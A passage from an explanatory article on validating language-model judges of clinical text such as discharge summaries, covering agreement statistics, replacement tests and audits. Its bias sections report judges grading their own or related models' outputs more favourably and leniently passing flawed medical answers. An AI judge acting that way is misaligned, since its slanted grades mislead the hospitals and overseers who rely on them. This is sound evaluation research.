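| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 950 summaries, or 95%, but it misses 30 of the 40 invalid ones. The agreement is high only because nearly every summary is valid and the judge passes nearly everything.

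Chance agreement here is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03, or 0.932, so Cohen's kappa is low:

kappa = (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.26

A low value like this doesn't reliably identify a poor judge, because much better judges can get one too. The original example judge, with its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, would find 28 of the 40 invalid summaries. Its kappa would be only 0.30, compared with 0.58 when a fifth of the summaries were invalid. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the smaller share of invalid summaries.

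Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* attributes it to the way kappa estimates chance agreement. If two raters call almost everything valid, kappa counts most of their agreement as chance, even if they agreed because almost everything was valid. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends another measure once one label accounts for more than about 60% of cases, which would include the original example, where 80% of summaries are valid.

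The usual alternative is *AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet developed. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. With two labels, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of outputs that the two raters call valid. It can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes more common. In the table, p is 0.965 and chance agreement is only 0.068:

AC1 = (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) = 0.95

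AC1 does get rid of the paradox. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of their ratings for schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00, which reflect the raw agreement better. But 0.95 is a terrible description of a judge that misses three quarters of the errors. Adding a third judge, which passes everything without reading it, makes the problem plainer:

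| Judge | Invalid summaries found (of 40) | Valid summaries failed (of 960) | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example judge | 28 | 96 | 89.2% | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| New judge | 10 | 20 | 95.0% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Raw agreement and AC1 are both highest for the useless judge and lowest for the judge that finds the most errors. Kappa separates the useless judge from the other two but hardly distinguishes between those two. AC1 is a reasonable measure of whether two clinicians apply a rubric the same way. For a judge meant to catch rare failures, evaluators should publish the first two columns, or the sensitivity and specificity calculated from them. They should also leave out verbal grades such as "almost perfect", which come from a scale made for kappa and, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing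 rater agreement in radiological studies*, don't suit AC1.

### Testing whether the judge could replace a clinician

None of these measures has an agreed pass mark, and even a good clinician won't match the majority of colleagues every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore use the clinicians themselves as the benchmark. Their "alt-test" checks whether the judge matches a group of clinicians about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three clinicians and usually 50 to 100 outputs. With clinicians A, B and C and 100 discharge summaries, it works like this:

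1. Set A aside. For each summary, find the share of the remaining clinicians who agree with A and the share who agree with the judge.
2. Count the summaries on which the judge did at least as well as A, and those on which A did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Suppose the counts are 90 and 94, which gives A a lead of four percentage points.
3. Use a t-test to check whether A's lead is reliably smaller than an allowance, written ε (epsilon). Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for casual online workers. Here the standard error is also four points, so A's lead is four standard errors below the 20-point allowance and the judge wins against A.
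4. Repeat the process for B and C, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the clinicians, which means two of the three here.

A judge can therefore win while being somewhat worse than the clinician. The allowance exists because the judge is cheap and clinicians are expensive, so it is largest for experts. That is a questionable rule for medicine, where the harm from a missed error may far outweigh the savings on a clinician's time. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to choose a different value, and a hospital would have good grounds for choosing a smaller one.

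The basic test is also unreliable when failures are rare. In one of the paper's datasets, 89% of the texts had the top score for consistency, so a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. Suppose three clinicians agree completely about 100 discharge summaries, of which 13 are invalid. With ε at 0.2, a judge that labels every summary valid would pass the alt-test. Weighting each summary by the rarity of its label fixes this by making the invalid summaries together count as much as the valid ones. That judge is then wrong on summaries carrying half of the total weight, so it fails.

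The paper's results also support checking each criterion separately. The paper tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets, including ratings of skin-lesion images. A dermatologist needs both the colour and the shape of a lesion. All the models that could read images passed when rating colour features, such as a bluish glow, but they struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

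If a hospital has only one specialist in a subject, it can use a variant that takes the specialist's labels as correct and compares how well the judge and junior doctors match them. This helps the hospital choose between the judge and junior doctors for the remaining work, but it can't reveal the specialist's mistakes.

Clinicians often label whatever they have time for, so different summaries have different raters. The alt-test doesn't suit such data, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that does. For each summary, the software draws three clinicians' labels at random and makes a second set in which the judge's label replaces one of them. It measures agreement within each set across all summaries using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of raters. It then repeats the calculation on hundreds of random resamples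 of the data.

By default, the test allows the judge to increase the clinicians' disagreement by up to a tenth. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement in the mixed set has to stay above about 0.56. The judge passes if the increase stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the resamples. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were better than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

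Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 47% when each model used its best prompting method. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. On four datasets, no model passed with the standard prompt, so even a better model still has to be tested on the task at hand.

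Both tests compare the judge with one more clinician from the same group. If all the clinicians miss the same kind of error, a judge that also misses it will pass.

### Two encouraging studies

The best-known evidence in favour of language-model judges for clinical text is *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a 2025 study by Emma Croxford and colleagues. It used the PDSQI-9 rubric, whose nine items include accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The same group had first tested the rubric in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), where physicians used it to score model-written summaries of real patient records. The physicians' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.867, so the model judges had a fairly consistent standard to match.

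The team used 160 of the 200 summaries for development and kept 40 for testing. Each judge received the patient's notes, the summary and the rubric, and scored every summary seven times. The team compared the median of those scores with the median from seven physicians. OpenAI's o3-mini, with five worked examples in its prompt, did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. On a second task, 31 summaries of patients' active diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

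These are good results for an early 2025 model, but taking the median of seven scores removes much of the random variation on both sides. A single run of the judge would probably agree less well with a single physician. The median difference between judge and physicians was zero, but at least a quarter of the scores were a point or more apart in the same direction. Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the physicians with the judge and found no significant change in the group's reliability, though this is weak evidence because the other raters were still physicians.

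The Mayo Clinic study has a larger test set and a more demanding task. The judge assessed whether each patient's question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly, which gives four possible labels. Its label matched the physicians' in 1,196 of 1,285 exchanges (93.1%), with a kappa of 0.852. Agreement was lowest on questions that the assistant answered but should have declined, with matching labels in 28 of 33 cases.

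High agreement is stronger evidence of the judge's accuracy here than in the rare-failure example, because 28% of the assistant's responses were incorrect. A judge that passed everything would have been right only 72% of the time.

Collaco and colleagues also read the 50 responses that the judge had rejected and the physicians had accepted. The judge had rejected half of them as relevant but not specific enough, for example about timing, and another ten as generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care. Many of these disagreements therefore came from the judge's stricter standard rather than a medical mistake. The main reservation is that the same Gemini model ran both the assistant and the judge, so both may miss the same errors.

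### The German audit

Pakull and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in November 2026. They took texts that clinicians at University Hospital Essen had already rated and gave them to six open-weight judges, which had 24 to 235 billion parameters. The four datasets covered three formats:

| Texts | Judge's task | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria from 1 to 5 | Three or four clinicians |
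| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answer two yes-or-no items | At least four |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Choose the better one on five criteria | Four clinicians |
| 710 sections of letters explaining cancer-board findings to patients | Find sections with errors | Two oncologists |

The team tried four configurations. The first was a plain prompt with the same rubric the clinicians had seen. The second added detailed rules from the clinicians' training material, and the third added example judgements. The fourth took a majority vote of three judges. The team ran every judgement three times.

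How well the judges matched clinicians depended heavily on the task. On the nursing summaries, most judges' scores were about as close to the clinicians' median as the human benchmark was. On the medical reports, all judges' scores were significantly further from the median than the benchmark was. In the paired comparisons, no judge reached the human accuracy of 0.91, and agreement between judges and clinicians (AC1) was only 0.20 to 0.50, compared with 0.52 to 0.88 for finding errors.

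The problem with AC1 arose in practice in the error-finding task, where choosing a judge by AC1 would have meant rejecting the one that found the most errors. Qwen3-235B with the detailed rules found 90% of the sections with major or critical errors, more than any other judge, but it had the lowest AC1 (0.517) because it raised many false alarms. MedGemma, a smaller model with medical training, found only 13% of those sections with the same type of prompt.

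The team then worked out what would have happened if a judge had replaced the clinicians. For each format, it used a judge that had agreed well with them. For scores and pairs, this was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, given example judgements, and for errors it was Qwen3-235B, given rules.

| Decision | Effect of replacing the clinicians | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score category | 57.2% changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
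| Winner of a pair | 41.7% changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Major or critical error | 10% missed | 5% to 18% |

The team chose these judges using the same data, so the judges might do somewhat worse on new texts. But replacing the panel with a single clinician would also have changed some scores, so not all of the 57.2% is due to the judge.

The score changes mostly went in one direction within each criterion, which random disagreement would not produce. On the medical reports, gpt-oss-120b rated nearly every summary more succinct than the clinicians did, by 1.31 points on average. It also overrated accuracy, which is the more worrying mistake, and underrated thoroughness.

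Swapping the order of the two discharge summaries, which should not matter, changed the judges' choice in 17% to 34% of comparisons. MedGemma agreed with the clinicians' majority 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 48%.

All six judges also favoured the model-written summaries more than the clinicians did. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of judgements and the model-written one in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge gpt-oss-120b preferred the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%, with no ties. Qwen3-235B wrote the model summaries and was also one of the judges, but other judges favoured those summaries more strongly, so a model's preference for its own writing can't be the main explanation.

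No prompt improved every judge on every task. The detailed rules increased the scoring error of all six judges, although they helped four of them find more errors in the letters. Example judgements made all six more accurate on the pairs, but in the letters they raised the share of errors found by 16.7 percentage points for one Qwen model and lowered it by 14.8 for another. The majority vote of three judges was not clearly better than the best single judges.

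Repeating a judgement with a different random seed also changed some verdicts. In the error task, repeated verdicts disagreed on 6.5% of items for gpt-oss-120b and 10.3% for Qwen3-235B. For scores and pairs, however, Qwen3-235B was among the steadiest judges and gpt-oss-120b was much less steady. A judge's stability in one format is therefore a poor guide to its stability in another.

The audit reports that judges diverged most from the clinicians where the clinicians were unanimous. This was true of the scores, but partly because the measure compares the spread of the judge's labels with the spread of the clinicians'. If four clinicians all give a summary 4 points, a judge's 5 matches none of them, but if they give 3, 4, 4 and 5, it matches one. Measured in points, the judges' errors were slightly smaller where the clinicians agreed. In the paired comparisons, too, the judges were least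 accurate where the clinicians were divided. The finding still matters, because ambiguity can't explain an error on a clear-cut text, but it doesn't show that judges do worse on clear cases than on doubtful ones.

All the texts came from one German hospital, and there were only 35 pairs of discharge summaries. Each dataset had only one format, so the poor results on pairs may have come from the format or from the texts. The team left out closed models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The results are therefore good evidence against replacing clinicians with these particular judges in German hospitals, but they don't show how well the leading closed models of late 2026 would do.

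### How agreement can be high while decisions change

The encouraging studies and the audit differ in language, texts and models, and they also measured different things. An intraclass correlation is higher when the judge's scores rise and fall with the clinicians'. The audit's 57.2% counts every change of category, whether from 4 to 5 or from 4 to 1, so the same judge can produce both a high correlation and a high rate of category changes.

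AC2, the version of AC1 for scores, can be high even when a judge is wrong about how many summaries are valid. As the audit used it, a one-point difference on a five-point scale gets 94% of the credit for exact agreement. Suppose clinicians give 50 summaries a 3 and another 50 a 4, and a judge scores every one of them a point higher. None of the judge's scores match the clinicians', yet its AC2 is 0.85. If a summary needs at least a 4 to be valid, the clinicians pass half of the summaries and the judge passes all of them.

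Such a judge would still be useful for comparing two versions of a system, because both would get the extra point. Pakull and colleagues accept this use as long as the evaluators report the bias. Subtracting a point would correct the scores in the invented example, but real biases are less regular. In the audit, gpt-oss-120b overrated the usefulness of the medical-report summaries and underrated that of the nursing summaries, so a correction based on one set would have made the scores for the other less accurate.

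A hospital should therefore apply its own pass mark to the judge's scores and the clinicians' scores, and count how many decisions differ in each direction. If it only wants to rank systems, it should check whether the judge and the clinicians rank them in the same order.

### When clinicians disagree

Some studies make a judge look good by counting agreement with any one of several clinicians, a test that gets easier the more the clinicians disagree. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), medical experts and GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries. All the experts agreed only 19.2% of the time, and groups of three agreed 54% of the time. GPT-4 matched at least one expert in 83% of cases. But if the judge and the experts all guessed at random among the three possible verdicts, the judge would match at least one of three experts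 70% of the time, and at least one of five 87% of the time.

Very low agreement between clinicians also makes the formal tests unreliable. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that judges answering at random began to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before testing any judge. That is a low threshold, and a hospital whose clinicians barely reach it should first find out why they disagree.

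When clinicians disagree moderately, the evaluators need a rule for combining their labels into one, and the choice of rule can change θ considerably. Suppose two clinicians label 1,000 discharge summaries. Both accept 740, both reject 140, and they split on 120. If one rejection is enough to make a summary invalid, θ is 0.74. If it takes two, θ is 0.86. If the clinicians discuss the split cases and accept half of them, θ is 0.80.

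In the German audit, the oncologists' labels followed the strict rule, so a section counted as containing an error if either oncologist flagged a serious one. This makes sense where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. The Mayo Clinic physicians discussed their disagreements, which takes longer but can correct simple oversights. Either method is defensible if the evaluators choose it before they see the judge's results.

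They should then report the judge's performance separately for unanimous and split cases. If both clinicians reject a summary because of a wrong dose and the judge passes it, the judge is almost certainly wrong. On a split case, the judge must disagree with one of them.

The split cases can also show whether the rubric needs a clearer rule. If the clinicians disagree about whether a missing vitamin counts as a medication error, they can agree on a rule and label those summaries again. If they disagree about what good care is, more discussion may produce a single label without real agreement, and the hospital would do better to report that between 74% and 86% of the summaries are valid, depending on how strict the clinician is.

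## Testing the judge for systematic bias

Comparing a judge's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts shows how often the judge is wrong. Evaluators also need to know why it is wrong, because averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. The basic test is to change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two summaries, and see whether the verdict changes. Some of these tests need no labels from clinicians.

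How much a judge's bias matters depends partly on whether it affects all systems equally, because a bias that differs between systems can change their ranking. Suppose the hospital compares two versions of its discharge-summary system, both with a θ of 0.80. If the judge has its usual error rates on both, each gets a raw pass rate of 78% and the comparison is fair. But if the second version writes longer summaries and the judge therefore passes 45% of its invalid ones instead of 30%, that version gets 81% and looks better than the first.

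| Bias | Test | When it can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order of presentation | Swap the two texts | One system's text always comes first |
| Length and style | Pad or rewrite a text without changing its content | One system writes longer or more polished texts |
| Preference for related models | Have several judges grade every system | One system belongs to the judge's model family |
| Leniency | Compare pass rates with clinicians' on the same outputs | One system makes more of the errors that the judge overlooks |
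| Reluctance to abstain | Include outputs that nobody could grade from the materials supplied | One system's outputs are harder to check |

### Order of presentation

If a judge picks the first of two summaries, and picks the first again after evaluators swap their order, its two verdicts conflict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on summaries that four models wrote of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four judges from 2024 and 2025 chose the better summary in each pair. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, swapping the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs.

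The judges mostly favoured whichever summary stood next to the article in the prompt. This bias was strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1. When the article came before the summaries, it chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second in both orders for 26% and the first for 7%. The same judge can therefore have opposite biases in two prompts for the same comparison.

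Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines the verdict when the judge can't tell which summary is better. Their evidence is indirect. Even with the best prompt, judges gave contradictory verdicts far more often on informativeness, which requires weighing one set of facts against another, than on fluency. But the summaries in pairs that produced contradictions were hardly more alike than those in other pairs. Because the summaries were very similar in all the pairs, this comparison may have been unlikely to find a difference.

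*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested a much larger set of 21 judges, including several of the leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, it measured how far the share of wins for answers shown in one position departed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off where possible, so the results may differ for judges that reason before answering.

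A judge's overall preference for one position can hide order effects because opposite errors cancel. In the *Guardian* test with the article last, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 11% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 12%. It had almost no overall preference for either position, but swapping the summaries changed the winner in nearly a quarter of pairs. Evaluators should report the share of changed verdicts as well as the overall preference. They should also repeat some comparisons in the same order, because a few verdicts would change even without a swap.

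Repetition alone does not reveal position bias, because a biased judge can give the same wrong verdicts every time. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for position bias, Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias and also the highest repeatability, at 0.992 out of 1.

Low bias on one task is also weak evidence of low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position imbalance of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But on a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 of them Haiku chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons.

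Grading one output at a time doesn't entirely avoid position bias, because the parts of the rubric also have an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed rubric order with scores averaged over balanced orders. With GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge it tested, the top-ranked answer differed between the two methods in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the rubric order for each output at least stops one position from always having the advantage.

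When a judge compares two texts, the standard remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins both times. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used both orders after finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76%. The procedure treats both systems being compared alike, but it leaves most pairs undecided with a judge like Llama 3 8B.

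Allowing the judge to answer "equal", with no other change, increased contradictions between the two presentation orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested. Judges often said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. Contradictions fell by 44% to 65% when judges could answer "equal" and also wrote an analysis of each summary on each criterion before choosing, compared with judging each criterion without either change. However, these judges named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of pairs and called most of the rest equal. The study had no human labels, so it is unknown whether the judges' greater consistency made them more accurate.

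### Length and style

People often rate longer summaries more highly, and judges may have learned the same preference. To test for it, evaluators can take 100 discharge summaries, add sentences that repeat existing content, and have a clinician confirm that the padded versions contain the same information. If the judge passes 78 of the originals and 84 of the padded versions, padding has raised the pass rate by six percentage points. The rubric for this test should not reward brevity, because the judge would then be right to score the padded versions lower. Evaluators also need to test for style bias, by rewriting the summaries in plainer or clumsier prose with the same facts.

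The best recent measurements come instead from texts that already differed in length, which makes them harder to interpret because a longer summary may contain more useful facts. In the *Guardian* study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a consistent winner. After the models revised each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, that share fell to 57%. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been due to better content, though the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

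Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). They recommend giving length bias less prominence when validating judges for standard comparisons of two answers, but that advice looks premature for clinical text.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compares how clinicians and language models score answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five language models and local clinicians wrote the answers. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five language-model judges scored them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Both groups scored the same answers, so the judges' preference for length can be compared with the clinicians'. For each standard deviation of added length, the clinicians' odds of giving a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20. The factor was also 1.20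 for GPT-5, but 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a length correlation of 0.0025 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and statistics, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a judge with little length bias when comparing chatbot answers may still favor longer medical answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that judges favor comprehensive answers. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content but showed no such pattern with missing content.

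The Rwandan study's prompt told the judges not to let length influence their scores, so such an instruction is not a reliable remedy. Limiting output length is more effective, but it changes the system under test, and a shortened discharge summary might omit a pending blood test. A hospital should impose a limit only if the limit will also apply in routine use. Otherwise, it can compare the judge with clinicians separately on short and long summaries to see whether the judge's error rate differs.

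### Preference for related models

A judge may favour text from its own model because the style is familiar, or because the judge and the generator make the same mistakes. To detect this, evaluators can have several judges grade the outputs of several systems and check whether each judge gives unusually high scores to outputs from related models.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model judges with physicians on a benchmark called MedQADE. Its 3,800 questions come from flashcards for German medical students, each with one blank to fill in. Five models answered every question, giving 19,000 answers. Ten physicians labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten rated the answers to the same 200 questions, and two rated those to each of the other 3,600, with the tenth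 physician adding ratings where there was no majority. Nine judges, including the five models that had written the answers, then graded all the answers by the same criteria. The set is deliberately hard. For 80% of the questions, no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word.

On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians gave the same label 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority label. An individual physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709, so this judge agreed with the majority about as well as a single physician did. The other eight judges' kappas ranged from 0.327 for the small model Gemma 3 4B to 0.616 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

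Good agreement didn't rule out favouritism. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's grades for its own answers with the average grades that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models graded their own answers higher, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B graded its own 4.4 points lower. In six further comparisons, a judge graded another model from its own family. Its grades were higher than those from other families' judges in five of them, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points lower. All 11 confidence intervals excluded zero.

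These figures probably include some general leniency. A judge that passes too many answers from every model will also pass too many of its own, and the comparison doesn't subtract this. The physicians' labels make it possible to check for self-preference, because a judge that favours itself should pass a larger share of its own incorrect answers than of other models'.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) separated the two effects. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations from HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to the shortened conversations, and the same four models then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it gave a confident answer as though nothing were missing.

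GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other judges passed 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 was also more lenient towards the other three models, passing 83% of their replies compared with the other judges' 78%. Subtracting that 5-point difference leaves about 11 points of apparent self-preference. The same calculation gives −2 points for Claude, 4 for Grok and 11 for Gemini.

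The evidence for general self-preference is modest. Four judges can be matched with four models in 24 ways, and matching each judge with its own model showed the strongest preference, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or 0.04. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 alone included zero. Zarei and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in the one model that served as both writer and judge in their study.

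Even so, the effect was large enough to change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own failure rate was 14% of conversations and it ranked second, behind Claude. With the other three judges, its failure rate was 30% and it ranked third, behind Grok. It also ranked third with all four judges, and removing any one of them didn't change the order.

The usual remedy for self-preference is a judge from another company. A detailed rubric isn't a substitute. Pombal and colleagues, cited by Afrasyab, found that self-preference persisted even with objective criteria and moved HealthBench-style scores by several points. Judges also differ in general leniency, so a hospital comparing two systems should grade both with the same outside judge. An outside judge, or a panel of judges, may still make the same errors as the tested system.

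Human graders can have the same bias. In the Rwandan study, the clinicians' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for answers by other clinicians as for answers by models. Among the model judges, Gemini had the largest preference for related models, with a ratio of 1.66. The clinicians' answers may have been better suited to Rwanda, but a hospital that compares human and machine summaries should also hide from its clinicians who wrote each one.

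### Leniency

Leniency is the most direct threat to an estimate of θ, because a judge that overlooks errors raises the raw pass rate. Evaluators can measure leniency by comparing the judge's pass rate with the clinicians' on the same outputs and counting the disagreements in each direction.

In the missing-information study, two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. Afrasyab, a physician, also labelled them. The four judges passed 66% to 84% of the replies. The stricter clinician passed 52%, and all four judges were significantly more lenient. The other clinician passed 70%; only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges passed.

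Fifty replies are enough to show that these judges were more lenient than one strict clinician, but not to measure the difference precisely. Grok's pass rate was 14 points above that clinician's, with a confidence interval from 2 to 27 points, so the true gap could be small or large. With 50 replies, a single pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and reducing that to five points would take nearly 400 replies. The 50 replies also came from only 33 different prompts, which adds to the uncertainty.

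More replies wouldn't settle which clinician was right. The two differed by 18 points, and Afrasyab suggests that both positions may be defensible, since one doctor wants to clarify before advising and another accepts conditional advice with a warning. The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 shortened prompts could still be answered safely, and that seven were rewriting or administrative tasks where expressing medical uncertainty would make little sense. But the judges were further from the clinicians on replies to clinical questions that lacked necessary information, so the faulty prompts don't explain the judges' leniency.

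Other judges are too strict or show no overall bias. Collaco and colleagues attribute the Mayo Clinic judge's lack of overall bias to the clearly defined task. In Rwanda, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight of the 11 criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and the other judges met it on three or fewer. The test compares average scores, so even an equivalent judge could be wrong about many individual answers. The average weighted kappa was only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians. Clinicians in each pair had discussed any difference of more than one point, which will have brought their scores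 closer together.

When rating answers for potential demographic bias, all five judges gave a perfect score to virtually every one of about 3,000 answers, though the clinicians saw problems in some. The judges' scores on this criterion are therefore almost useless for telling a system that treats patients fairly from one that doesn't. The judges did not fail in this way on the related question of whether an answer suited local conditions. A hospital can check for such failures by giving the judges answers with known faults, such as one that recommends weaker pain relief because of a patient's ethnicity.

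Williams and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to the clinicians' knowledge of local practice, which the rubric did not supply, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. They used one simple prompt and suggest that Rwandan guidelines or better examples might help. When the judges graded in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's scores moved 0.24 points further from the clinicians', but GPT-OSS's moved 0.13 points closer.

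Telling a lenient judge to be stricter may only make it fail more outputs, including valid ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a study of whether chatbots leave out important medical information. Worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions raised GPT-5 Mini's error recall on HealthBench answers from 68% to 84%, but did not improve its ability to tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, fell from 0.66 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50.

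### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues tested how well three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, its medically trained relative OpenBioLLM 70B, and GPT-5 Mini) could find incomplete answers using several rubrics. The test included 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had recorded every omission and its severity, and 1,281 answers from HealthBench. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one setup in which the labels and the judges shared a scoring method. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges saved almost no work.

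Judges and clinicians often reached the same verdict for different reasons. When a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% of cases and not at all in 30.2%. One such answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician's reason was that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that it didn't say when to stop and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make lifting unsafe.

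The judge's objection sounds reasonable, and an answer can have two real omissions. DeLucia and colleagues also used GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, to compare the reasons, and GPT-4.1 produced the HealthBench labels by applying physicians' criteria. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the judges' outright errors show a similar mismatch. A judge that wrongly passed an incomplete answer usually had not identified the omission that mattered to the clinicians, and one that wrongly failed a complete answer had usually cited the absence of something inessential.

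Verdicts that are right for the wrong reason can mislead a hospital when the system changes. Suppose clinicians fail many discharge summaries for omitting pending test results, and the judge fails the same summaries for lacking general advice about when to return to hospital. The judge seems accurate because its verdicts match the clinicians'. The developers then add the standard advice to every summary, and the judge starts passing them although the test results are still missing. The raw pass rate rises while θ stays the same, so the new version wrongly looks better than the old one.

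To guard against this, clinicians can write down the main reason for each rejection in the calibration set, the outputs that both they and the judge have labelled. The hospital can then count how often the judge gave the same reason, which is easier if the rubric has separate items. Clinicians should also label some summaries from each new version, because the judge's old error rates may no longer apply.

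### Reluctance to abstain

When a judge grades an output it can't assess, its verdict is a guess, and evaluators can't tell from the verdict that a clinician should review the output. MedQADE allowed physicians and judges to abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed best with the physicians, graded all 19,000 answers.

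The prompt's wording may be partly responsible. It described the judge as a medically knowledgeable person and then reserved abstention for raters without the necessary medical knowledge. Models may also have less need to abstain than specialists do. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, and a neurologist has good reason not to grade an unfamiliar question about obstetrics. The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, agreed least with the physicians, so frequent abstention does not indicate a careful judge.

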